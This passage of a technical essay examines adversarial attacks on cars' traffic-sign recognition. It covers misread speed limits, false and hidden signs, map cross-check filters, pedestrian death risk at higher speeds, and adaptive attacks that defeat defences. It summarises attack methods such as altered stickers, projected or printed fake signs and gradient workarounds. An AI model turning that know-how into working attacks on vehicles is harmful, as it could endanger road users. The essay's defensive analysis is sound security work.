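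Only the laboratory error would pass a map cross-check with a tolerance of 10 mph. The test on the Teslas therefore shows a weakness in cars without a good filter. But 85 is the only misreading McAfee names for those cars, so we can't tell from this test whether the attackers could have made them read 45.

McAfee found that many people who saw the taped sign did not notice the alteration. This lends some support to Mobileye's reply that such a sign could also fool people, but it doesn't show what speed limit they would have read. A driver who misread the sign as 85 would probably realise that the limit was wrong for an ordinary street, but one who didn't know the street would have no such reason to doubt a 45. People are therefore a weaker safeguard against errors that pass the filter than against those it already rejects. Mobileye's reply doesn't apply to near-infrared patterns, which people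 can't see.

McAfee also did what it described as very limited testing on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not appear to be vulnerable. Mobileye told McAfee that its newer versions dealt with the problem. The test result suggests that Mobileye had fixed the known weakness, but it is weak evidence about whether an attack developed for the newer camera would work.

An attacker can also choose a reading more easily by making a false sign. In Portcullis Labs' *Is your sign signed?* (2017), security researchers at Cisco printed speed limits on plain paper and held them up as a car drove past. The car displayed values of up to 130 mph, although the highest limit in Britain is 70 mph. Portcullis Labs concluded that the car did not check whether a sign was genuine "or even sensible". It suggested setting a maximum value for each country and using satellite positioning to determine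 which country the car is in.

The researchers tested only one car and did not try to find out how its software worked, but a working check against British limits would have rejected the 130 reading. A similar failure has happened without an attacker. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *BMW Fiasco* (2023) discusses a Sunday Times report about a BMW X5 that misread signs and accelerated towards 110 mph on a 30 mph village road in Essex. Limits of 110 and 130 km/h are common in continental Europe, so the cars may have accepted any limit used somewhere in Europe without checking the country or the unit.

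A maximum of 70 mph would have caught both errors, but it would accept a reading of 45 from a sheet of paper on a 35 mph street. An attacker can print any value on a false sign, or project any value from a drone, as in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera*. If a car responds to false signs, an attacker can therefore cause every reading that the filter accepts. The drawback for the attacker is that people can see the false sign while it is there.

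### Are neighbouring limits easier to confuse?

A filter compares two speed limits by their numerical difference, while a classifier tells them apart by appearance. The filter would block only attacks that were already hard if neighbouring limits were the easiest to confuse, but it would leave the attacker few workable attacks if they were the hardest.

A confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier gives each possible answer for each true sign, could show which accepted values an attacker can cause. It would have to cover signs under attack, with every speed limit as the target in turn. Zimmer and colleagues provide part of such a table by reporting the success rate for turning each German limit into 20 km/h, in simulation at 2,000 lux, with 150 images of each limit.

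| True limit (km/h) | Error (km/h) | Success in causing a reading of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 30 | 91.3% |
| 60 | 40 | 81.3% |
| 70 | 50 | 99.3% |
| 80 | 60 | 92.0% |
| 100 | 80 | 88.7% |
| 120 | 100 | 95.3% |

In these results, the size of the error hardly affects how easy it is to cause. The correlation between the two right-hand columns is about −0.1, and 70 was as easy to turn into 20 as 30 was. But seven pairs with the same target are weak evidence, and in all of them the sign is misread as a lower limit. Misreadings that are too high are the dangerous ones, and the results for 120 km/h are only an average over all the other limits.

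The stop sign tests by Eykholt and colleagues, however, provide weak evidence that a classifier can treat neighbouring speed limits as similar. When their German classifier read the altered sign as 80 km/h, its second choice in nine of the 12 cases was 70 or 100, the limits on either side of 80 in its training data. But it usually gave its second choice a probability of 1% or less.

Resemblance between digits may matter more than either pattern. A 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 4, which could explain why the Teslas read 35 as 85. If so, the filter on the 35 mph street would remove the easiest error and leave harder ones. Of the four wrong readings it accepts, 40 should be the hardest to cause, because both digits have to change. On European signs, 50 looks similar to 60, so a filter with a tolerance of 10 km/h would accept an error that is easy to cause. These are guesses from the shapes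 of the digits, and an engineer should check them on the classifier in the car.

### The missing test

None of these experiments shows whether an attacker can get a near-value error past a map cross-check in a production car, which is the main gap in the evidence about plausibility filters. McAfee's reading of 45 came from a laboratory classifier, and the cars it tested read 85. Morgulis and colleagues caused chosen errors in a production car, but do not mention a map or say how many of the errors were small. Zimmer and colleagues caused small errors, but only in simulation, on research models.

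Existing results don't support a confident prediction of the outcome. The 40% success rate on the test track suggests that chosen errors can carry over to production systems, but Wang and colleagues found that hiding attacks seldom carried over to the commercial cars they tested. The cars in the McAfee and Morgulis tests are also old now, and newer sign readers may be harder to fool.

The engineer can still record how strong the evidence is for each accepted error. For the 35 mph street, tests on research classifiers support 25 and 45, but 30 and 40 have not been tested directly as misreadings of a 35 sign. Removing 30 and 40 for that reason would be a mistake, because an untested attack might work, and even a failed attack shows only that one method did not work on one system. A false sign could also produce any of the four values.

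## Checking for signs that are missing or hidden

An attacker who makes a sign disappear leaves the filter with no reading to check, so they don't need to produce one of the four false limits that would pass it on the 35 mph street. If the missing sign is a stop sign, the car may drive into the junction without slowing down.

When a speed limit sign is missing or hidden, a car that relies on its camera keeps the last limit it accepted. For example, if a 45 mph road leads into the 35 mph street and the 35 sign at the start of the street is gone, the car continues with a limit of 45. This is the highest wrong limit that the filter would have accepted there with a correct map, and the attacker achieves it without fooling a classifier.

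A sign can disappear because someone takes it down, something covers it, or someone alters it so that people still see it but the detector does not. Only altering it this way takes skill in machine learning. Taking a sign down or covering it requires no knowledge of the car and affects every passing car and its driver. When a sign is altered, the driver can still notice the detector's mistake, but the sign may stay up longer because nobody sees a reason to report it.

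### Hiding signs from production cars

The best evidence on altered signs comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, using a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which model was which. One car detected only stop signs, two detected only speed limits and one detected both, which made five pairs of car and sign. For each pair they tried three published attacks, each built once on each of two public detectors, for 30 combinations in all.

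Only these three attacks had already hidden real signs from models they were not built on. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them from the papers with advice from the original researchers. On the models they were designed for, the rebuilt attacks worked in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

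The researchers drove each car towards each sign three times, in sunshine on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before reaching a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded (6.67%), compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer attacks. Both were stop-sign attacks on the car that could detect both types, and both worked in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked. Published transfer rates are evidently a poor guide to which attack will work on a particular car. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed against all four cars here, while the attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded.

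The overall result is much more certain than the result for any one combination. If an attack fails in all three drives, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Three drives are therefore too few to show that a car resists a particular attack.

Maps do not explain the failures. The signs stood on a roof, where no map would have listed them. For 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, Wang and colleagues also found no evidence in websites and manuals that the cars combine camera readings with other sources. Manuals may omit such details, but the map cross-check could be less common in American cars than the patents suggest.

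### Why one detection is enough

Part of the explanation is the sign memory described earlier, which keeps a detected sign until the car has passed it. To measure this memory, Wang and colleagues parked each car, put a sign in view for one or three seconds, and then hid it for 20 to 60 seconds. When they drove past the sign's location, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every run. The fourth had lost it in every run, even after only 20 seconds.

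With such a memory, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough for the car to store it. A false sign needs to be detected only once. Let p be the chance that an attack works at one of these moments and n the number of moments. If the moments are independent, then over a whole approach

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

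If each attack has a p = 0.9 chance of success at each of n = 10 moments, the attacker hides a real sign in about 35% of approaches and gets a false sign accepted in nearly 100%. To hide the sign in 90% of approaches, the attacker would need about a 99% chance of success at each moment.

In practice, the moments are correlated because the car sees the same stickers in much the same light. This narrows the gap between the two attacks but cannot reverse it. The chance of hiding a sign at every moment is at most the chance of hiding it at the weakest moment, while the chance of a false sign working at least once is at least its chance at the best moment. If each attack always worked either at every moment or at none, both would succeed with probability p.

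Wang and colleagues turned the same reasoning into two measures that researchers can calculate without a production car. They divide the approach, of length d, into k equal stretches and measure f, the share of frames in which the attack works, for each stretch. A car travelling at speed v that needs t seconds to store a sign covers a distance of vt in that time, so it has d/(vt) chances to store the sign during the approach. Each stretch contains c = d/(kvt) of these chances. The measures, called SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, are

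SysHA = f₁ᶜ × f₂ᶜ × … × fₖᶜ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᶜ × (1 − f₂)ᶜ × … × (1 − fₖ)ᶜ

In a white-box test on a stop sign, RP2, one of the three attacks, hid the sign in practically every frame from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Its average over the six stretches was 57%, but for a car at 30 mph, its SysHA is about 15% if the car needs one second to store a sign and about 2% if it needs half a second.

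Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the exact storage time, so Wang and colleagues averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The table compares the ordinary averages with SysHA. The transfer figures are averages over six other detectors.

| Attack | White-box, average per frame | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average per frame | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
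| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The transfer attacks average 39% per frame but only 13% by SysHA, which is much closer to the 6.67% measured on the production cars. Memory could explain much of the gap between the published rates and the car tests. It can't explain all of it, because the car without a memory resisted every attack and the only car that the attacks fooled had one. That car's stop sign detector may have been weaker than the others.

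Hiding attacks might well do better on a road than the 6.67% suggests, because the speed limit on the roof was 5 mph and a slow car has more chances to detect a sign. Suppose an attack works in 90% of frames at every distance, the approach is 50 metres long and the car needs one second to store a sign. The formula then gives a SysHA of about 9% at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The real difference is probably smaller, because a slow car sees nearly the same view many times.

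### Memory makes false signs easier

Remembering detected signs protects a car against hiding attacks but makes it more vulnerable to false signs. Wang and colleagues compared the hiding and appearing versions of the SIB attack. In the white-box test, hiding looked about three times as effective when judged by the per-frame average. When they accounted for the memory of detected signs, the false sign succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%. In transfer attacks, the figures were 64.2% and 12.4%.

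A later test on production cars fits this prediction. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used images that look like street art or logos but that software detects as a sign. They drove two cars from leading brands past the images ten times in each set-up, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. Of the 121 people who were shown the images, only 21% thought there was a real sign in them.

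One of the two false signs was a 5 km/h limit, which a map cross-check would reject on almost any road. The other was a children-crossing sign, which has no number to compare with a tolerance. To judge a sign like that, or a false stop sign, a filter must check whether the map lists such a sign at that place.

Memory has a less predictable effect on an altered speed limit, such as a 35 sign that the car reads as 45 from some distances and correctly from others. Wang and colleagues note that the effect depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. The attacker needs the false reading in the last stretch before the sign if it does, or at the far end of the approach if the car keeps its first reading. They did not test which rule the cars follow, so an engineer would have to find out before choosing the distances at which to test the sign.

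### When someone has taken the sign down

Sign memory can't help with a sign that is completely covered or was taken down before the car arrived, because the car never detects it and so has nothing to store. In the formula, p is 1 at every moment, and 1ⁿ is 1 for any n. Driving the same route the day before doesn't help either, because the cars in the test didn't keep a sign in memory after passing it. Memory does help if leaves or a parked van hide the sign for only part of the approach, because one clear view is enough.

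A crash in Florida led to a well-documented case about a missing stop sign. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, which records overturned US convictions, three 18-year-old men drove into an intersection in Hillsborough County without stopping shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, and a truck that had the right of way hit their car and killed them. The stop sign was lying out of sight at the side of the road.

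Police charged three people aged 19 and 20 who had stolen nearly two dozen signs in the area. They admitted to taking many signs but denied taking this one. In May 1997 a jury convicted them of manslaughter and grand theft, and the judge sentenced each to 15 years in prison.

An appeals court overturned the manslaughter convictions and ordered a new trial. Judge Davis (2001) wrote for the court in *Baillie v. State* that the prosecutor's closing remarks were a fundamental error in an "extremely close case". Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in May 2001. A defence witness had testified at the trial that he saw a truck backing towards the sign the day before the crash and later found the sign on the ground. At a hearing in 1998, several more people testified that it had been down for days. The case is still good evidence that a missing stop sign can contribute to deaths, but it does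 not establish that a thief or vandal removed this one.

The reason the sign was down makes no difference to a car. If the witnesses were right, every vehicle that approached from that side for several days had no sign to read. A camera could not have supplied the missing information, but a map made before the sign fell could have.

### Comparing the map with what the camera detects

A map is like a sign memory that lasts between journeys and that many cars can share. A car can use it to check for missing or hidden signs as well as misread ones. The car looks up the signs ahead on its route, works out where each should come into view, and notes whether the camera detects it. For stop signs, there are four possible cases.

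| Map | Camera | Possible reasons | Risk in following the camera | Risk in following the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Detects it | The sign is there | Usually none | Usually none |
| Stop sign | Detects nothing | Someone took down, covered or altered the sign; something blocks the view; or the authorities removed it lawfully | The car misses a stop it should make | The car brakes for a sign that was lawfully removed |
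| No stop sign | Detects one | The sign is new or temporary, false, or meant for another road | The car brakes for a false sign | The car ignores a real stop sign |
| No stop sign | Detects nothing | There is no sign, or it is new and something hides it | The car misses a hidden new sign | The car misses a hidden new sign |

If a car always follows the camera when the camera and the map disagree, the map gives no protection against an attacker who hides a sign or puts up a false one. Always following the map defeats both attacks wherever the map is correct, but the car then ignores every stop sign put up since the last map update. It also keeps stopping where the authorities have replaced a stop sign with a roundabout or given the road priority, and drivers behind it have no reason to expect it to brake there.

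The designer could also combine the sources. If the car stops when either source indicates a stop sign, hiding a sign works only if the map lacks it too, but a false sign or an outdated map is enough to make the car brake needlessly. If the car stops only when both agree, neither of these alone causes a needless stop, but hiding a real sign is enough to make the car miss it.

For speed limit readings, requiring every check to agree kept out the most errors. For stop signs, requiring agreement protects against false signs but makes the car more likely to miss real ones. Accepting a stop sign from either source has the opposite effect.

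#### What a missing detection is worth as evidence

When the map shows a stop sign and the camera doesn't detect one, the chance that the camera missed a real sign depends on the accuracy of both. Suppose a map contains 10,000 stop signs, and the authorities have lawfully removed 50 of them since the last update. If the camera misses 1% of the remaining 9,950, there are about 100 missed signs and 50 outdated entries. A car that stops whenever the map shows a stop sign would be right in about two thirds of these disagreements.

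If the camera improves and misses only 0.1% of signs, there are about 10 missed signs, while the 50 outdated entries remain. The car is then right to stop in only one sixth of the disagreements. The check causes as many needless stops as before but catches fewer missed signs, so designers of good cameras may be tempted to drop it. These figures are invented, and they leave out attacks. An attack at one junction would barely change the overall figures, but it could affect every passing car of a vulnerable model.

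The car needs other evidence to tell an attack from a lawful removal. A stop line usually remains on the road after someone steals the sign, so seeing one suggests that the stop still applies, as does seeing other cars stop there. If something blocks the camera's view, the car should give the missing detection less weight, because the camera would not have detected the sign even if it were there.

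#### How soon the car must decide

A car can check for a missing speed limit sign after passing the place where the sign should be. If the map shows a change from 45 to 35 there and the camera has detected nothing, the car can switch to 35 or show the limit as uncertain. In the example at the start of this section, the delay would put the car over the limit for only a few seconds.

A car must detect that a stop sign is missing early enough to stop before the junction. At 35 mph, a car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 41 metres to stop. If its camera can detect a stop sign from 50 metres away, roughly the distance at which the runs on the roof began, the car has about nine metres, or just over half a second, to detect that the sign is missing before it must brake. At 25 mph it needs only 21 metres to stop, which leaves about two and a half seconds.

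The longer a car waits for its camera to see a stop sign, the harder it has to brake. It could instead start slowing down for every stop sign on its map before the camera can see it, and speed up again if there is no sign. But the car would then also slow down at every outdated map entry.

### What carmakers say about stop signs in maps

Several carmakers now use both cameras and maps at junctions, in quite different ways. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, in the Model S manual, describes a function that slows the car to a stop while cruise control or automatic steering is on. The function relies mainly on the cameras, and up-to-date maps make it more accurate. Tesla warns that even the latest map lacks some stop signs, so the car may ignore an intersection hidden by a tree, a large vehicle or a sharp curve.

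Tesla uses the map without a sign in one situation, stopping the car where the map shows that the road ends at a T-junction. The car also stops at some road markings, so it might still stop where someone has removed the sign but the line remains. Conversely, Tesla warns that a false detection may make the car slow down unexpectedly. The manual does not specify what happens if the map contains a stop sign but the camera has a clear view of the place and detects nothing.

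Mercedes-Benz describes a rule much closer to requiring agreement. Its Traffic Sign Assist can warn a driver who is about to drive past a stop sign, at speeds of up to about 70 km/h, but only if the signs are clear, for example when the car detects more than one stop sign or the navigation map confirms the one it has detected. The rule should prevent many warnings about false signs. It does not protect against a hidden sign, because the map can only confirm a detection, not replace it. It could also suppress the warning at a genuine new stop sign that stands alone and is not yet in the map.

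The BMW Group's priority warnings also depend on visible signs or lights. MINI (2025) says its function needs signs or traffic lights that clearly regulate the right of way, and that obscured signs and outdated navigation data can limit it. BMW (2021) says the iX's system is limited at junctions without give-way signs, stop signs or red lights. A junction whose stop sign has been removed looks like one of these to the camera.

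General Motors uses the map differently in Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system. According to GMC's *About Super Cruise*, the system sometimes uses a high-precision map to alert the driver to take control, for example when the car approaches an intersection. The driver is still responsible for stopping at stop signs. A map-based alert should work even if the camera can't detect the sign, and an outdated map entry causes an unnecessary takeover instead of a sudden stop. But the driver may not see the sign either. If it is lying beside the road, even an attentive driver has to recognise from the junction itself that another road may have priority.

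## Weighing the harm of errors that pass

Of the four wrong readings that the filter accepts on the 35 mph street, 45 is the obvious choice for an attacker who wants to hurt someone. The error is only 10 mph, compared with 50 mph in McAfee's test, but danger grows faster than speed because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A car at 45 mph has 65% more energy to lose before it stops than the same car at 35.

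### Where the car would have stopped

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 41 metres ahead. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. At 35 mph, the car travels about 23.5 metres during the reaction and 17.5 metres under braking, so it stops just in time. At 45 mph, it travels 30 metres before the brakes act and is still going about 36 mph when it reaches the pedestrian 11 metres later. It would need 59 metres to stop, so it could hit a pedestrian anywhere between 41 and 59 metres away, a range in which the slower car would stop in time.

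The same calculation works for any misreading. If v₁ is the true limit, v₂ the false one, τ the reaction time and a the braking rate, then at the point where the slower car stops, the faster one has the speed

v = √( v₂² − v₁² + 2aτ(v₂ − v₁) )

With no reaction time, the last term disappears and the strength of the brakes no longer matters. A car braking from 45 mph would still be doing √(45² − 35²), or about 28 mph, at the point where it would have stopped from 35, so quick reactions can reduce the harm of a misreading but can't remove it.

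### The risk to a pedestrian

*Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, AAA Foundation, 2011) estimated how the risk of death depends on impact speed, using American crashes from 1994 to 1998. It put the average risk at 10% at 23 mph, 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph. Cars have changed since then, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drew a new curve from 202 more recent crashes. That curve, published in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024), reaches 10% at 31 mph, 25% at 37 mph and 50% at 42 mph.

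The table combines both curves with the braking example, interpolating between the published points. Its figures assume that the car was travelling at the speed limit it had read. The filter accepts a reading of 50 only if the map is out of date.

| Limit read | Speed after 41 metres | Risk of death, Tefft | Risk of death, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 or lower | 0 | none | none |
| 40 | 25 mph | 12% | 3% |
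| 45 | 36 mph | 33% | 21% |
| 50 | 44 mph | 58% | 61% |

The two curves give similar risks for fast impacts but not for slow ones. On both, the second 5 mph of error adds more risk than the first. Going from 40 to 45 mph nearly triples the risk on Tefft's curve and multiplies it by seven on the newer one.

A pedestrian's age matters about as much as the misreading. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), the journal version of Tefft's work, estimates that a 70-year-old faces about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit 11.8 mph faster. The height of the vehicle's front also matters. Monfort and Mueller estimate that a 35 mph impact causes serious or fatal injury 52% of the time at a typical car's height and 91% of the time at a typical pickup's. They left out everyone under 16, so their estimates don't cover children.

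Automatic emergency braking provides some protection that doesn't depend on reading signs. Monfort and Mueller cite a study in which cars that brake automatically for pedestrians had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes. The same study found no benefit on roads with limits of 50 mph or more.

### From one emergency to a whole road

Most drivers who do 45 on a 35 mph street never meet a pedestrian at the wrong moment. To estimate the overall effect of speed, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, combined studies of places where the authorities had changed a speed limit or its enforcement. Two models fitted the results very well. In the power model, the effect depends on the ratio of the new average speed to the old one:

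Y₁ / Y₀ = (V₁ / V₀)^α

In the exponential model, it depends on the difference:

Y₁ / Y₀ = e^(β(V₁ − V₀))

Y is the number of deaths, or of accidents with injuries, and V is the average speed of traffic in km/h, before (0) and after (1) the change. The best estimates are α = 5.5 and β = 0.08 for deaths, and α = 3.9 and β = 0.06 for injury accidents.

If all traffic on the street went from 35 to 45 mph, a rise of 16.1 km/h, deaths would increase to 4.0 times their former number under the power model and 3.6 times under the exponential one. Injury accidents would increase to about 2.7 or 2.6 times their former number.

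These figures are less precise than they look. Only one estimate for deaths came from roads with a starting speed between 50 and 60 km/h, the range that includes 35 mph. Its exponent was 6.5, with a standard error of 3.6. For injury accidents at about this speed, Elvik and colleagues mention British studies with exponents of 1.4 to 1.5 and a Canadian study with an exponent of 10.3. A rise from 35 to 45 mph would increase injury accidents by about 40% under the lowest of these exponents and multiply them by 13 under the highest.

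One misled car is also a different case from a road on which everyone drives faster. Elvik and colleagues re-analysed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars that had crashed with those of other cars. They found an exponent of 3.5, or a coefficient of 0.046, so a driver who went from 35 to 45 mph would be 2.1 to 2.4 times as likely to crash. The result depends heavily on the method. In one of the studies, 29 of the 234 cars at 60 km/h had crashed, and nine of the 15 at 75 km/h. The odds ratio is almost 11, but the curves that Elvik and colleagues fitted to that study give less than 3. The studies also did not allow for differences between drivers, and people who choose to speed may take other risks that a careful driver whose car has misread a sign does not.

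The harm depends on the baseline risk as well as the multiplier. Suppose that traffic on the street causes one death per 100 million miles, that each misled car holds the false 45 limit for a mile, and that the exponential model holds for a single car. Misled cars would then cause 2.6 extra deaths per 100 million passes. If the sign misleads 1,000 cars a day for a month, the expected number of extra deaths is about 0.0008, or one chance in 1,300. These inputs are invented, and a school or a busy crossing on that mile would raise the result. But one altered speed limit sign would probably kill nobody, and an attacker would need many signs, or one in a very dangerous place, to do much harm this way.

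### Limits that are too low

The same models would predict fewer deaths if all traffic slowed down, but a single car that reads 35 as 25 is slower than the traffic around it, so the danger is being hit from behind. Suppose the next car follows 1.5 seconds behind at 35 mph, and the misled car slows gently to 25. If the following driver did not react, the cars would collide after about six seconds with a speed difference of 10 mph. Most drivers would brake in that time, and a collision at that difference would seldom be serious unless it pushed the misled car into something else.

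The filter is most effective against readings that are too low. In tests by Zimmer and colleagues, a classifier read 100 km/h as 30. A car that made this error could cause a severe rear-end crash, but a map cross-check would reject the reading. A false stop sign could be worse than any low limit, since the car may brake to a standstill. Reading 25 or 30 on the 35 mph street is mostly a nuisance, though repeated slowing may tempt other drivers into risky overtaking.

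### Missed stop signs

Missing a stop sign belongs at the top of the ranking. Suppose one vehicle a minute uses the crossing road, and two vehicles collide if they reach the junction within a three-second window. A car that drives straight through then has about a one in 20 chance of colliding if nobody brakes or swerves. Even if only one in 1,000 such collisions were fatal, driving through once would be about 2,000 times as dangerous as the mile at 45 mph in the last example.

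Most passes still end without a crash, as the Florida case shows. In the Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997), a public defender pointed out that other people had driven through the junction and survived. At least 11 witnesses noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash, but none reported it.

Cars with driver assistance have also run stop signs that were in place. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 in New Jersey failed to stop at one and hit a turning Honda, killing its 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The reporting rule covers any system active within 30 seconds of impact, so the report doesn't prove the system was in control at the junction. Lambert mentions no tampering with the sign, but the crash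 shows the harm a missed stop can cause.

### Display, offer or adopt

The harm of a false limit also depends on what the car does with it. If the car only displays the number, the driver has to act on it, and drivers respond weakly even to real changes in the limit. In the data Elvik and colleagues collected, average speed rose by 2.1 km/h when Hungary raised a limit from 80 to 90 km/h, and by 3.3 km/h when Turkey raised one from 100 to 110. On some Israeli roads, the average changed by more, or in the opposite direction. If a driver who saw a false 45 sped up by 3 mph instead of 10, the risk of death under the exponential model would be about 1.5 times normal instead of 3.6 times. Unless the driver missed the real sign, they will also have seen that it shows 35.

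If the car offers the limit and the driver accepts it with a switch, the full 10 mph takes effect, but the driver has a chance to reject it first. A car that adopts the limit by itself leaves the driver to notice the change afterwards, which is hard at 45 mph on a wide street where other drivers are doing 40.

A test in Belgium suggests how such an error might look in traffic. Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km with Tesla's supervised self-driving system in July 2026. According to Claims Journal, the car's screen showed that it had recognised 30 km/h signs but often displayed a limit of 50 km/h. The car averaged 44 km/h in these zones, and Tessier (2026), in *Tesla FSD épinglé par un test belge*, reported that it exceeded the limit in 55% of 30 km/h sections. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, an adult pedestrian's risk of serious or fatal injury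 is about 17% in an impact at 30 km/h and 41% at 44 km/h.

Nobody had altered the signs, and the camera had apparently read them correctly, so the fault probably lay in how the system chose between sources. The test doesn't show that the false 50 caused the speeding, since Tesla says its cars match the speed of surrounding traffic. But it suggests that a supervising driver may let an error of this size pass. The Flemish transport ministry responded that the driver "remains 100% responsible".

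### The argument that the risk is small

Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee research, did not think the attack was a serious danger to motorists. He told Claims Journal, in its report on the test, that it was "quite improbable that we'll ever see this in the wild," at least until cars are truly autonomous. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, agreed in *Researchers fool an old Tesla into misreading a speed limit sign* (2020) that such an attack was unlikely to happen or to cause danger.

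So far, there seems to be no public case of a crash that investigators blamed on an adversarial sign. The known examples are demonstrations. *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* (Loveday, 2020) describes one in which a British YouTube channel used fake signs to change the speed limit that a Model 3 detected and to cause false stops.

Someone who only wants to cause a crash also has little reason to learn machine learning, because damaging or stealing a sign is easier. A county engineer told the Los Angeles Times that about a quarter of all the road signs put up around Tampa are vandalized, stolen or knocked down by vehicles.

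That argument is strong for indiscriminate vandalism but weaker for someone who wants to affect one make of car, or to leave a sign that looks normal to everyone else. The Tampa figures also count against the idea that people need a serious motive. One defence lawyer said half the potential jurors admitted taking a road sign. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, also thought the attack dangerous, because "you just have to access the world that we're in".

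The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that attacks are rare. A car that reads 85 on a city street attracts attention, but one that reads 45 looks like any other speeding car, and its plausibility filter records no rejection. Police would have little reason to inspect the sign after a crash. Outsiders can't easily check either. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November on further deaths in which Tesla's systems were active, and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. None of this is evidence that attacks have happened.

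The other main part of the argument is driver supervision, which works only while the driver is watching. In 2019, George McGee's Tesla went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph with Autopilot on while he bent down to look for his phone. According to WLRN (2025), the car passed flashing lights and a stop sign. It hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it and badly injuring her boyfriend. A jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and a judge upheld the $243 million verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee missed a stop sign and flashing lights, so he is unlikely to have noticed a false 45 on the dashboard.

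### When nobody supervises

Povolny's exception for autonomous cars now applies on some streets in Austin, Texas, where Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service on September 3, 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, describes cars without a conventional steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, so a passenger who noticed a wrong speed limit could not brake in the ordinary way.

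A month later the regulator began to evaluate a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. The complaint in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 cars and is based on three links to video footage, with no reported crashes. By mid-October the agency had not decided whether to open a full investigation, and the notice doesn't mention altered signs. But school zones show how an error could pass every check and still do great harm. The lower limit applies only at certain times, so the street's ordinary limit is a legal value, fits the road and may well be the number in the map. A filter would therefore accept it even while children are crossing.

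The Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) also mentions two federal investigations of Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, over cars that did not fully slow or stop for school buses. An American school bus carries a folding stop sign, which no map can list in advance. If the software misses the sign, there is no driver to correct the mistake.

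Without supervision, errors also become less independent. Robotaxis with the same software and cameras are likely to make much the same mistake at an altered sign, whereas human drivers may each respond differently. The number of misled cars in the earlier estimate could then approach the whole fleet that uses the street.

A fleet also has an advantage here, because its operator can compare what the cars see. Templeton argued in the discussion below his post that every driverless car checks the map again as it drives, which makes differences between a detailed map and the street obvious. That would expose a false reading of 45 on a street mapped at 35 if the car reports every difference, even when the filter accepts the reading as within tolerance.

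## Testing the filter against an attacker who knows it

Testing a plausibility filter with altered signs from earlier attacks shows only how often those attacks happen to produce readings outside the filter's accepted set. It is the quickest test, since it only requires showing the signs to the car and counting the false readings that the filter rejects. The result will usually look good, because the people who made those signs were not trying to pass a filter.

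### How static tests have misled researchers

Researchers first learned this with image classifiers. Most attacks on a neural network use its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the output. A defence can look strong merely because it makes the gradient useless, for example by altering the image at random or adding a step such as rounding, whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly.

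Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on this effect, and had mostly made errors harder to find without removing them. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. When a step had no usable gradient, they ran it as normal but calculated the gradient as if it were a similar, smooth step. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

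In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observed that nearly all new defences were being tested with adaptive attacks, up from close to none in 2017. They chose 13 recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and broke every one. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one. The successful attacks used known techniques and were simpler than those in the original tests.

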